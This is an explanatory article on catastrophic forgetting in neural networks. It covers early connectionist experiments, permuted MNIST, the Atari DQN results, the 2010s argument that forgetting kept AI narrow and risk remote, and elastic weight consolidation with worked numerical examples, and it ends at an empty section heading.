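# Catastrophic forgetting and the argument that neural networks could not accumulate skills

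## What catastrophic forgetting is

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of an earlier skill when an artificial neural network trains on something new. People usually forget gradually, and a pianist who takes up the violin does not suddenly lose the ability to play the piano. Psychologists who used neural networks as models of human memory described the effect in 1989 and named it catastrophic interference, a term still used alongside catastrophic forgetting.

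The effect matters outside psychology because a system that learns many skills in sequence has to keep the old ones while it learns new ones. Researchers call this ability continual learning. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, deep neural networks "almost completely lack" it, although they rival human intelligence in other ways. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu called forgetting a central challenge in developing versatile machine learning systems. During the 2010s, some researchers treated it as a barrier to general AI.

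### How training on one task undoes another

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many adjustable numbers called weights, which hold everything it has learned. Training measures error with a single number, the loss, which is near zero when the outputs match the targets in the training data and grows as they miss. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. In a network with several layers, backpropagation computes these directions, working from the output back to the input. The loss covers only the examples currently in use, so the procedure doesn't account for what the weights did for earlier data.

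How the data arrive therefore matters. In sequential training, the network learns one task after another without going back to earlier data. Joint training mixes the data from all tasks, so the loss always reflects all of them.

A model with two weights can show the difference. Its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, where x1 and x2 are the inputs, and both weights start at 0. Task A has one example, in which the input (1,1) should give 2. Because both inputs are 1, gradient descent raises both weights by equal amounts until they reach (1,1), where the output on A is 2.

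Task B also has a single example, in which the input (1,0) should give 0. At the weights (1,1) the model outputs 1. Gradient descent lowers w1 from 1 to 0 but leaves w2 unchanged, because the second input is 0 and so w2 has no effect on B's error. The new weights (0,1) solve B, but the output on A has fallen from 2 to 1.

The model had room for both tasks. With the weights (0,2) it outputs 2 on A and 0 on B, and joint training arrives at exactly those weights, because the combined error (w1 + w2 − 2)² + w1² is zero nowhere else. Returning to A after B, then to B again, also approaches them:

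| Training | Weights afterwards | Output on A (target 2) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| then B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| then A again | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| then B again | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
| A and B jointly, from the start | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Each further round halves the remaining error on A. *APECS*, a paper on a model of associative learning, points out that larger networks also eventually settle on weights that capture two mappings if training alternates between them often enough. The order of training, not a shortage of capacity, caused the loss in the example.

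How much training on B disrupts A depends on how much their inputs overlap. Training on B moves the weights along B's input, which changes A's output in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs, here 1·1 + 1·0 = 1. If B's input had been (1,−1), the dot product would have been 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, and training on B would not have changed A's output.

Ramasesh and colleagues derived the general form of this for a network whose earlier layers stay frozen, so that only the last layer learns the new task. Write g(x) for the list of features that the frozen layers compute from an input x. During training on new examples x′, the output on an old example x changes by

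Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x,x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′), with Θ(x,x′) = g(x)·g(x′),

where η is the step size and ∂L/∂f(x′) states how strongly the new loss pushes on the output for x′. If old and new examples share no features, Θ is zero and the network forgets nothing. Overlap alone does not produce forgetting either, since a second task identical to the first amounts to more practice. Forgetting should then be worst for tasks of intermediate similarity. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, agreed with that prediction. The same experiments located most of the damage in the layers nearest the output: when the researchers reset those layers to their values from before the second task, accuracy on the first task rose markedly.

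### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

In the late 1980s psychologists had high hopes for connectionist models, their term for neural networks used to model human memory. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen tested one on arithmetic that children learn by rote. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, describes it as a three-layer network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. It learned sums and products easily when it was trained on the whole set of problems. McCloskey and Cohen then taught it addition in two stages, first the 17 "ones" facts (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly, and then the corresponding "twos".

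Murre reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos and to 30% after two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that they fell to 20% within five learning trials, 1% after ten, and zero by the fifteenth.

New learning interferes with old learning in people too, so some loss of accuracy in a network was to be expected. For a human comparison, McCloskey and Cohen used a 1959 study by Barnes and Underwood, in which volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for example) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first pairs fairly gradually, while a network in a closely matched experiment lost them catastrophically.

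Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, trained networks on items one after another and then tested whether the networks still recognised them, as psychologists test people. The networks rapidly lost well-learned items as they learned new ones. Their ability to tell studied items from unfamiliar ones also did not improve steadily with learning, and in some cases it declined. Ratcliff varied the type of network and the size of the patterns, so the result did not depend on one design.

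McCloskey and Cohen thought the field had taken years to notice the problem because their colleagues, who knew that new learning disturbs old learning in these models, tended to describe the disturbance as mild or easy to avoid. French compares the shock of their finding to that of 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that perceptrons, an early kind of neural network, could not compute certain functions. The comparison conveys how worried people were but overstates the evidence. Minsky and Papert had shown that no setting of a perceptron's weights could compute those functions, whereas McCloskey and Cohen's network could learn all the sums when trained on them together.

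French's review attributes catastrophic forgetting to the single set of shared weights in which a network stores everything it learns. Sharing weights lets the network generalise from one case to another and keep working when its input is noisy, but it also means that learning something new changes the weights that hold what it learned before. French describes learning as movement through a space in which each point is one setting of all the weights. The network finds a point that suits the first set of patterns, then moves to a point that suits the second, and nothing ensures that the new point still suits the first. Even a short move can ruin performance on the first set, because the space contains what French calls weight cliffs.

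The wider problem is called the stability–plasticity trade-off. A learning system must be able to take in new information without disrupting what it has already learned. In the two-weight model, freezing both weights after task A would preserve A but make B impossible to learn, while leaving both free lets training on B damage performance on A. Training can avoid both extremes by moving the weights from (1,1) towards (0,2), lowering w1 and raising w2 by equal amounts, which keeps A's output at 2. Nothing in gradient descent on B alone keeps the weights on this path. Later methods such as elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, are meant to steer training along such paths.

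Catastrophic forgetting may not be limited to machines. French's review describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They were no quicker to learn the 40-second interval the second time, as if learning the 8-second interval had erased it. Rats that had learned both intervals during the same period could later switch between them rapidly. French suggests catastrophic forgetting as one reasonable interpretation but leaves open which animals are prone to it.

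The severity of forgetting also depends on what a network learned beforehand. The early experiments used small sets of arithmetic facts and word pairs, and their networks began with random weights. In 1993, McRae and Hetherington showed that in domains with a lot of internal structure, a network first trained on a random sample of the domain did not suffer catastrophic interference afterwards. New examples resembled what the network had already learned, so they required little change to its weights. These networks were tiny by present standards, and the result does not settle how a large language model behaves.

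### Measuring the loss

Researchers usually measure forgetting on a task as the network's best earlier accuracy on it minus its accuracy at the end of all training. In McCloskey and Cohen's experiment, forgetting on the ones was 43 percentage points after one run through the twos (100 minus 57), 70 points after two, and 100 points by the fifteenth trial. With more tasks, researchers usually average forgetting over all but the last one. Suppose a network trained on three tasks reaches 95% on the first and ends at 70%, and reaches 90% on the second and ends at 88%. It has forgotten 25 and 2 points, an average of 13.5, even though nearly all of the loss was on the first task.

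Accuracy can also overstate forgetting. The early studies counted an answer as remembered only if every output unit came within 0.5 of its target, so a network could score zero and still be close. Hetherington and Seidenberg, who repeated the arithmetic experiment in 1989, therefore measured how long the network took to relearn the ones. It relearned them faster than it learned a set of threes it had never been trained on, an effect psychologists call savings. French adds that later work found cases of more severe loss, and by 1999 most discussions of forgetting included both accuracy and relearning time.

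Researchers can also measure forgetting by tracking the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Bell and Lawrence (2021), in *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, count a task as forgotten when its loss rises by more than an acceptable margin after training on the next task. They trained small two-layer networks to sort images of stripes by how closely spaced the stripes were. In one sequence, the dividing line between "fine" and "coarse" moved from task to task, and the loss on the first task rose from 0.087 to 1.412. In the other, the dividing line stayed the same but the tilt of the stripes changed, and the loss rose only from 0.076 to 0.079. Giving every image even odds would produce a loss of about 0.69, so the networks in the first sequence did worse than that on their original task, because they confidently applied the new rule to it. The networks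 and training procedure were the same in both sequences, so the amount of forgetting depends on the pair of tasks as much as on the network.

### Permuted digits and the networks of the 2010s

Catastrophic forgetting received little attention after the 1990s, even for several years after deep learning revived in 2006. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) tested whether the newer networks and training methods still had the problem. Each network trained on an "old" task until it stopped improving, then on a "new" one. The researchers used either ordinary gradient descent or dropout, which switches off a random selection of units for each training example so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. They paired each method with four activation functions (the rules by which units turn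 their summed input into an output) and tried 25 random configurations of every combination.

They chose three pairs of tasks. Both tasks in the first pair used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, but each used a different scrambled order for the images' 784 pixels. This test, now known as permuted MNIST, became a common benchmark. The scrambling makes the images unreadable to a person but no harder for a network of this type, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. The two tasks are therefore equally difficult and have the same structure, and differ only in which part of the image each input represents. In the second pair, the network judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, first for one category of product and then for another. The third pair combined a review task with a digit task.

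The newer networks also forgot. Every method faced a trade-off between adapting to the new task and remembering the old one, and the best activation function differed between task pairs. Only dropout helped consistently, giving the best results on the new task, on the old task and on the compromise between them for all three pairs.

On permuted MNIST the networks basically managed both tasks. Inspection of the best network suggested that its first layer hardly changed and its higher layers adapted to the scrambled input, which fits the later finding by Ramasesh and colleagues that the layers nearest the output change most. The team had hoped that a network would instead keep its concept of a pen stroke and learn only which pixels now made one up.

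These results probably overstate the networks' performance somewhat. Training on the new task ended when the combined error on held-out examples from both tasks stopped improving. Strictly sequential training would not allow using old data to decide when to stop. The published curves also show the best trade-offs that any of the 25 configurations reached at any point in training, and a typical network at the end of its training would have done worse.

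It is less clear why dropout helps. It lets engineers train larger networks without overfitting (memorising the training examples at the expense of performance on new ones), and Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the extra capacity left more room for the old task. On digits alone, their best network with dropout had about 56% more weights than the best without it. But on the pair of tasks that combined reviews with digits, the best networks with dropout were usually smaller than the best without it, and dropout still improved the results. Murre had found in 1992 that enlarging the middle layer of his small networks from 5 units to 20 did not reduce interference and, if anything, made recall slightly worse.

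## The 2010s case that networks could not accumulate skills

By the mid-2010s deep learning systems could match or beat people at particular tasks, but researchers usually trained each network on only one. A well-known example came from DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained a separate network for each of 49 Atari 2600 video games, using little more than the screen image and the score.

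Their system, the deep Q-network (DQN), uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Given the current screen, the network estimates how much reward will eventually follow each joystick action, and the system usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training adjusts the weights to bring each estimate closer to the points received plus the network's estimate for the next screen.

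DQN used the same design for every game, including the number of layers and the training settings, which the researchers had chosen after informal trials on five of the games. It beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games. On 29 games, it scored more than 75% of what a professional games tester achieved after about two hours of practice. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* described the system as working "out of the box" across the games.

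Mnih and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 49 games, starting from random weights and using 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. Training on all the games took about five years of play (49 × 38 = 1,862 days) and produced 49 networks. They called DQN the first artificial agent "capable of learning to excel at a diverse array of challenging tasks". That is a fair description of the training method, but no single network learned more than one game.

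Learning even one game was difficult when the network trained on frames in the order they arrived. Consecutive frames resemble each other, and the network's actions determine which frames come next. If it mostly moves left, most of its new examples come from the left side of the screen. DQN therefore stored the latest million frames and trained on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay, and its scores were lower without it. Mnih and colleagues described the problem as instability, not forgetting, but replay resembles joint training within a single game.

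### The argument in five steps

Systems like DQN lent support to a wider argument that deep learning would not soon lead to general AI, and so would not soon be dangerous. Set out in full, it has five steps:

1. A general intelligence has to accumulate skills, which means learning new ones while keeping the old.
2. Neural networks overwrite old skills when they train on new ones.
3. Joint training does not solve this, because the tasks interfere with each other or because keeping and reusing all the data costs too much.
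4. Neural networks will therefore remain narrow systems, competent at one task or a few closely related ones.
5. Fear of superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond the best human minds in almost every field, is therefore premature.

Researchers who worked on forgetting supplied the first three steps of this argument, and they regarded forgetting as a problem to solve. Those who dismissed fears of superintelligence started from the narrowness of existing systems and attributed it to causes other than forgetting.

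### Why a general system would have to accumulate skills

In *These are three of the biggest problems facing today's AI*, published by the technology news site The Verge on 10 October 2016, DeepMind research scientist Raia Hadsell said that no neural network in the world, and no existing method, could recognise images, play Space Invaders and also listen to music. She said general AI would need something that could learn multiple tasks, "but we can't even learn multiple games".

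Hadsell also co-wrote *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), which introduced elastic weight consolidation. In it, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues started from the premise that a general system must learn and remember many different tasks, and wrote that the lack of algorithms for continual learning "remains a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence".

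That premise alone does not require learning in sequence, since a system could in principle learn everything before anyone used it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added that in the real world, the boundaries between tasks may be unmarked, tasks can change without warning, and a task may not come up again for a long time. A system facing these conditions cannot have a complete list of tasks in advance, so it has to add skills over time.

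DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had the same concern. In March 2017 it launched Lifelong Learning Machines, a four-year programme to develop systems that improve with experience. The announcement, *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), is about adapting to surprises, such as a driverless car meeting situations its programmers did not foresee, and does not mention forgetting. DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) described the aim as systems that adapt continually "without forgetting previous learning".

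### How badly the Atari networks forgot

The DQN experiments could not show whether a network would lose its skill at one game while learning another, because each network was trained on only one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this by training a single network, somewhat larger than the original, on ten games one after another. For each run they picked the ten at random from the games that DQN could play at human level or better. The order was random, and games could recur several times. At intervals they tested the network on all ten without letting it learn from the tests.

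"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" (2017) trained a network on ten Atari games and scored each from 0, for random play, to 1, for human level or above, so a network that had mastered all ten would score 10. With ordinary gradient descent, the network never learned to play more than one game at a time, and its total stayed below 1.

DQN could reach human level on each of these games separately, so their difficulty does not explain this result. Returning to earlier games did not help much either. In the two-weight model of the previous section, alternating between two tasks gradually led to weights that suited both. The Atari network also revisited its games, but it trained on each for long stretches, and it did not accumulate skills over the length of the experiment.

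A later article in UnHerd describes how Hadsell would train a network to play Pong until it won every game without conceding a point, then train it on Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Afterwards, the network lost at Pong as heavily as it had won before.

Many researchers drew a stronger conclusion than these experiments supported. According to Kirkpatrick and colleagues, catastrophic forgetting was widely thought to be an *inevitable* feature of neural networks. The Atari result did not show whether a training procedure other than ordinary gradient descent would forget less, and the same paper proposed one.

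### Objections to training on everything at once

The obvious reply to all of this is joint training, and supporters of the argument gave three different reasons why it would not work.

According to The Verge, Hadsell said that nobody could train a network on all the Atari games at once, because the rules of the different games interfered with one another. This is the reporter's paraphrase, and it is hard to reconcile with the paper she co-wrote that year. In it, Kirkpatrick and colleagues state that joint training prevents forgetting, and they cite two projects from 2015 in which a single network successfully played several Atari games. Both projects first trained separate networks on individual games and then used those networks to teach the single one. Hadsell may have meant that nobody could train one network on many games directly, without such teachers, but the claim as reported was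 too strong.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues instead objected that joint training is impractical for large numbers of tasks. When tasks arrive one at a time, joint training requires the system to record its earlier data and replay them alongside the new data, and the amount it must store and replay grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

Hava Siegelmann, who managed the DARPA programme, was concerned with systems already in use. To prepare a machine learning system for a new kind of situation, engineers had to take it out of service and retrain it on additional data, which she called "just not scalable". DARPA (2019) later described this retraining as long and arduous, and said it was needed because new information "overwrites the existing training set". Strictly speaking, training overwrites the weights, not the training set. Joint training is possible because the old data can still be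 used if someone has kept a copy.

A network can need much more training when tasks arrive one by one than when they arrive together. As a rough calculation, if each Atari game needs one unit of training and a mixture needs as many units as it has games, learning 49 games together takes 49 units. If the games instead arrive one by one and engineers retrain the network on everything so far each time, the first game takes 1 unit, the second 2, and so on up to 49. The total is 49 × 50 / 2 = 1,225 units, or 25 times as much. With N tasks the ratio is (N + 1)/2, so it grows as tasks accumulate.

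Storage is a smaller obstacle. DQN's memory for one game held a million frames of 84 by 84 pixels, about 7 gigabytes at one byte per pixel. A thousand tasks of that size would need about 7 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk.

The cost objection is therefore strongest for a system like the driverless car, which has to learn continually from what it encounters. It is much weaker for a developer who can collect data for many tasks beforehand and train on all of them once.

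### From forgetting to narrowness

In March 2017, a journalist blamed forgetting for the narrowness of AI (Sci-Tech Today, 2017). The article called most AI programs one-trick ponies because "to learn a second, they must forget the first". One of its examples was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that could beat the best human players at the board game Go but could not play tiddlywinks.

Forgetting cannot explain why AlphaGo played only Go, because it had been trained on nothing else. It learned from thousands of human games and then from millions of games against itself. Likewise, each of the 49 Atari networks was narrow because it had trained on a single game. Forgetting does explain why engineers could not go on to train AlphaGo on chess and expect it still to play Go. That matters a great deal if the only way to build a broad system is to add skills one by one, and much less otherwise.

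Experts who called these systems narrow often had different limits in mind. In ASU Now's *AI taught itself to beat us at our own game* (November 2017), Subbarao Kambhampati, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, discussed AlphaGo Zero, a newer version of AlphaGo that had learned Go entirely by playing itself. He called it an impressive technical achievement but "still an example of narrow AI", and thought people romanticised skill at Go and chess as a sign of high intellect.

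Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made a much fuller case in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018), which listed ten concerns about the technique and argued that general AI would need other methods alongside it. Forgetting is not among the ten. The closest is that deep learning presumes a largely stable world, but his example is a system for predicting flu epidemics from search trends that failed when conditions changed. His main complaint was that networks generalise poorly beyond their training data.

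Marcus's Atari evidence concerned transfer, the use of what a system learned in one situation to do better in another. Researchers at the company Vicarious had tested a more efficient successor to DQN on slightly altered versions of Breakout, and it failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that the system had never learned concepts such as "wall" or "paddle", only responses that worked in a narrow range of familiar scenes.

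An experiment he ran in 1997 shows the same weakness without any change of task. He trained small networks to output whatever binary number they received as input, using only even numbers as training examples. The networks handled some new even numbers but failed on odd ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the networks had only seen 0 as the correct last digit, and they turned 1111 (15) into 1110 (14). They had not forgotten anything, since they had never been trained on odd numbers.

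Solving forgetting would therefore not have satisfied Marcus. One challenge he proposed for AI was general game playing, in which learning one first-person shooter should improve performance on another with different images and equipment. He ruled out DeepMind's Atari system because it learned each game separately, and he wanted "cumulative, transferrable knowledge". A single network that remembered all 49 games but learned a fiftieth no more easily would also fail his test.

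Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, set an even higher standard in The Verge. He considered it minor to notice that Breakout and Pong both have paddles and balls, compared with people's ability to see a likeness between the structures of an atom and the solar system.

### From narrowness to the dismissal of AI risk

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, drew the conclusion about risk most directly. He told GeekWire that the idea of AI taking over "just has no foundation", because AI systems had only ever done very narrow tasks.

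Etzioni applied the same reasoning to AlphaGo after some news stories treated its victory over the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 as a sign that superintelligence was coming. Engelking's *Smart Robots are Still Far From Reach* quotes him calling it "a narrow success that took years of work from a large group of people". He said that AlphaGo could not play chess or talk about Go, and that his six-year-old was smarter. In O'Reilly's *What AI needs is a dose of realism*, he said more generally that superhuman success on one narrow task does not bring even human-level performance across the many things people do.

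In an interview for Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, Etzioni named reasoning, background knowledge and natural language understanding as problems that remained despite AlphaGo. He did not attribute AlphaGo's inability to play chess to catastrophic forgetting, and solving it would not obviously have fixed any of the problems he named.

Etzioni also asked other researchers. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results of his question about when superintelligence would arrive, which drew 80 replies, a response rate of 41%:

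| Expected arrival of superintelligence | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

These answers show that the respondents did not expect superintelligence soon. But three-quarters of them expected it eventually, and the question was about timing, not danger. A reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that Etzioni had not addressed the argument that made Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* influential.

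Marcus also briefly dismissed fears of "the apocalyptic variety", writing that they still seemed for now to be the stuff of science fiction. He was more worried that AI research would get stuck on a limited class of models.

None of these people made the whole five-step argument. In these statements, Etzioni and Marcus did not appeal to forgetting, while Hadsell, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, and Siegelmann drew no conclusion about superintelligence. The complete argument is a reconstruction that combines one group's account of a technical obstacle with the other's reasons not to worry. Its last step, which infers that future systems will be safe because existing ones are narrow, needs a separate defence.

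The people who described the obstacle were also trying to remove it. In the same Verge interview, Hadsell presented progressive neural networks, her team's way of linking separate networks so that a new one could use what earlier ones had learned, but warned that the chain would eventually grow too large to manage. Kirkpatrick and colleagues called the lack of continual learning a key barrier in the introduction to a paper that offered a way past it. DARPA also planned for success. Its programme called for ways to monitor a system that keeps learning and intervene when necessary, and for limits on its adaptation that the system could not override.

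## Methods for learning tasks in sequence

Kirkpatrick and colleagues regarded forgetting as a flaw in ordinary gradient descent that a better training procedure could repair. Their method slows changes to the weights that earlier tasks rely on. Other researchers gave each task its own weights, or kept retraining the network on samples of its old data.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) takes its idea from experiments on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow stronger, and so do the dendritic spines, the small outgrowths where neurons receive those connections, which get bigger. The enlarged spines persist for months while the mouse learns other things, and when experimenters erase them, it loses the skill. Kirkpatrick and colleagues inferred that the brain keeps a skill partly by making the connections that hold it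 harder to change. EWC likewise makes the weights that matter most for a learned task harder to change.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare their method, elastic weight consolidation, to a set of springs. After training on task A, a spring ties each weight to the value it has learned. The springs are stiff for weights that matter a great deal to A and loose for the rest, and training on task B has to pull against them. The method can work only if some solution to B lies near the solution to A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues think this is likely in a large network, because many different settings of its weights perform equally well.

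The stiffness of the springs follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new data arrive. Seen this way, training looks for the most probable weights given the data. After task A, every possible setting of the weights w has some probability, written p(w | A). When task B arrives, Bayes' rule updates that probability, and in logarithms the update is a sum:

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B | A)

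The first term on the right is the log probability that a network with weights w gives to the correct outputs for B, which is the negative of the loss on B, L_B. The last term does not depend on the weights, so it does not affect training. The middle term holds everything that task A implies about the weights. A system that could store it exactly would no longer need A's data, and training on A and then B would lead to the same weights as joint training.

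Nobody can compute the middle term exactly for a large network. EWC approximates it near w∗, the weights at the end of training on A. The loss on A is at a minimum there, so its slope is zero, and what matters for small moves is its curvature, or how steeply it rises on either side:

−log p(w | A) ≈ ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij (w_i − w∗_i)(w_j − w∗_j) + a constant

H_ij describes how much the slope for weight i changes when weight j moves. For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries. Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept only the million on the diagonal, where i and j are the same weight. They estimated these with a quantity called the Fisher information, F_i, which is close to the curvature near a good minimum and needs only the first derivatives that backpropagation can supply. Training on B then minimises

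L(w) = L_B(w) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (w_i − w∗_i)²

The number λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) shows, through a step-by-step derivation, that λ stands in for the number of training examples in task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose its value by trial.

The Fisher information F_i measures how strongly the network's predictions depend on weight i. It is the average of (∂ log p(y | x, w)/∂w_i)² over task A's inputs x and over outputs y sampled from the network's predictions. If a small change to the weight hardly alters the network's output probabilities, F_i is near zero and the weight is held only loosely to its old value.

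For a network that outputs a single number f, the true value y is usually assumed to differ from f by a random error with variance 1. Then log p is −½(y − f)² plus a constant, and its derivative is (y − f) · ∂f/∂w_i. Squaring this and averaging over the error leaves (∂f/∂w_i)². In the two-weight model from the first section, where the output is w1·x1 + w2·x2, the Fisher information of each weight is therefore the square of its input.

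### Two worked cases

Suppose that in task A the input (0.1, 1) should give 1, and in task B the input (1, 1) should give 0. The loss is half the squared error, which matches the assumption above, and λ is 1. Starting from zero, training on A gives the weights (0.10, 0.99), which produce an output of 1.09 on B. The Fisher information is 0.1² = 0.01 for w1 and 1² = 1 for w2, so the second spring is a hundred times as stiff as the first.

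Plain training on B lowers both weights equally, because both of B's inputs are 1, and A's output falls to 0.40. With EWC, training stops where B's pull on each weight balances the spring. The pull is the same on both weights and equals B's remaining output, s. The first weight therefore falls by s/0.01 = 100s and the second by s, which gives s = 1.09/102, or about 0.01. The first weight falls by 1.07 and the second by 0.01, which leaves A's output at 0.88.

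| Training on B after A | Weights afterwards | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before B | (0.10, 0.99) | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| Plain gradient descent | (−0.45, 0.45) | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Equal springs on both weights | (−0.26, 0.63) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| EWC | (−0.97, 0.98) | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| EWC with the full matrix | (−1.11, 1.11) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Equal springs do badly on both tasks. They hold back w1, which A hardly uses, as firmly as w2, which A needs.

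EWC does much worse on the example from the first section, where the input (1,1) should give 2 in task A and the input (1,0) should give 0 in task B. After training on A, both weights are 1. Both of A's inputs are 1, so the two springs are equally stiff. B does not use w2, which stays at 1, while w1 falls from 1 to 0.5, where its spring balances B's pull. The network then outputs 1.5 on A and 0.5 on B, an error of 0.5 on each.

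The best weights for both tasks are (0,2). Reaching them requires w2 to rise as w1 falls, but the diagonal of the matrix holds no information about such trade-offs. The off-diagonal entry is the product of the two inputs, 1·1 = 1. Including it makes the penalty half the square of (change in w1 + change in w2), which is zero whenever one weight rises by as much as the other falls. Training then finds (0,2) exactly.

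No value of λ lets the diagonal version solve both tasks here. For any w1 between 0 and 1, A's output falls short of its target by 1 − w1 and B's output exceeds its target by w1, so the two errors always add up to 1. Changing λ only changes how that total is split between the tasks. The diagonal approximation is poor whenever the weights used for a task work together, as they usually do in a neural network.

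Both cases also depend on computing the Fisher information with outputs drawn from the network's predictions. Many implementations instead use the *empirical* Fisher information, which takes the correct answers from the training data. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that examples the network already fits well then contribute almost nothing to the penalty, although later training can still make the network forget them. In both worked cases the network fits A perfectly, so the empirical version would make the penalty zero for every weight, and EWC would give the same result as plain training.

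According to *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025), Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe their exact implementation of EWC well and released no official code. A large proportion of continual learning studies still use EWC as a baseline, but two studies that report results for it may have tested noticeably different methods.

### Tests on scrambled digits and Atari games

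Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, the scrambled digits that Goodfellow and colleagues had used. Earlier attempts, including those by Goodfellow's group, had achieved reasonable results on at most two scramblings. Kirkpatrick's group trained a network on three in a row, without returning to earlier data.

With plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first task dropped as soon as training on the second began, and it kept dropping as more tasks followed. Penalizing changes to all weights equally slowed the drop, but the network could not learn the second task properly, much as in the first worked case. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the network learned each new task and retained the old ones.

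On longer sequences, they compared EWC with dropout, the best of the remedies Goodfellow and colleagues had tried. They gave dropout a favorable test, trying 50 random combinations of settings and using held-out examples from all the tasks so far to decide when to stop training. Dropout still failed as tasks accumulated, while errors under EWC grew only modestly.

They also examined where the network had stored the tasks, by comparing which weights had high Fisher information for each. Tasks that differed only in a small square of scrambled pixels relied on similar weights throughout the network. When nearly the whole image was scrambled, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared the layers near the output, since both tasks had the same ten digits as outputs. EWC can therefore reuse weights when tasks have something in common. Otherwise it needs unused weights,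 which will eventually run out in a network of fixed size.

The Atari test from the previous section was much harder. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten different sets of ten games from a pool of 19 and ran each set from four random starts.

With plain gradient descent, the network's total score stayed below 1 out of 10. With EWC, it learned to play several games, though its total fell short of what ten separate DQN networks would have scored. The two methods' scores began to diverge when games that EWC had already protected came up again, as one would expect if EWC's penalty was responsible for the difference.

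The network also had several aids besides EWC:

- It had about four times as many weights as the standard DQN network.
- Each unit had its own bias (a number added to its input) and gain (a number that multiplies the result) for every game. The network shared all its other weights between games.
- Each game had its own store of up to 500,000 past experiences for experience replay.
- A separate component worked out which game was on the screen.

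The last component kept a simple statistical model of each game's screens, based on how often each pixel took each value. For every stretch of play, it picked the model that best fitted the screens and updated only that one. It also kept one blank model, and if that fitted best, it treated the game as new. Telling the network which game it was playing improved scores only modestly, so the recognition evidently worked well.

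These aids limit what the Atari result proves. Ten games require up to five million stored experiences, ten sets of gains and biases, and a separate penalty on weight changes for every game that has had at least 20 million frames of training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe the network as having fixed resources, which is true of its shared weights but not of everything stored alongside them. Still, the system never replayed an old game while learning a new one, so the retention came mostly from the protected weights.

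Kirkpatrick and colleagues also investigated why EWC fell short of separate networks. They trained a network on a single game, added random noise to its weights and measured its score. Noise concentrated on the weights with low Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher information does identify important weights. But noise restricted to changes that, according to the Fisher information, should not have affected the output at all did as much harm as the concentrated noise. The pattern was the same whichever game they used. They concluded that their method underestimated how much certain weights mattered, which they thought was probably its chief limitation.

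In March 2017, DeepMind's *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks* presented these results as evidence that catastrophic forgetting is not insurmountable. The Atari test supports that modest claim, since a single network remained able to play several games that it would have forgotten under plain training. The test is weaker evidence that EWC would work for hundreds of tasks.

### The dispute over a third task

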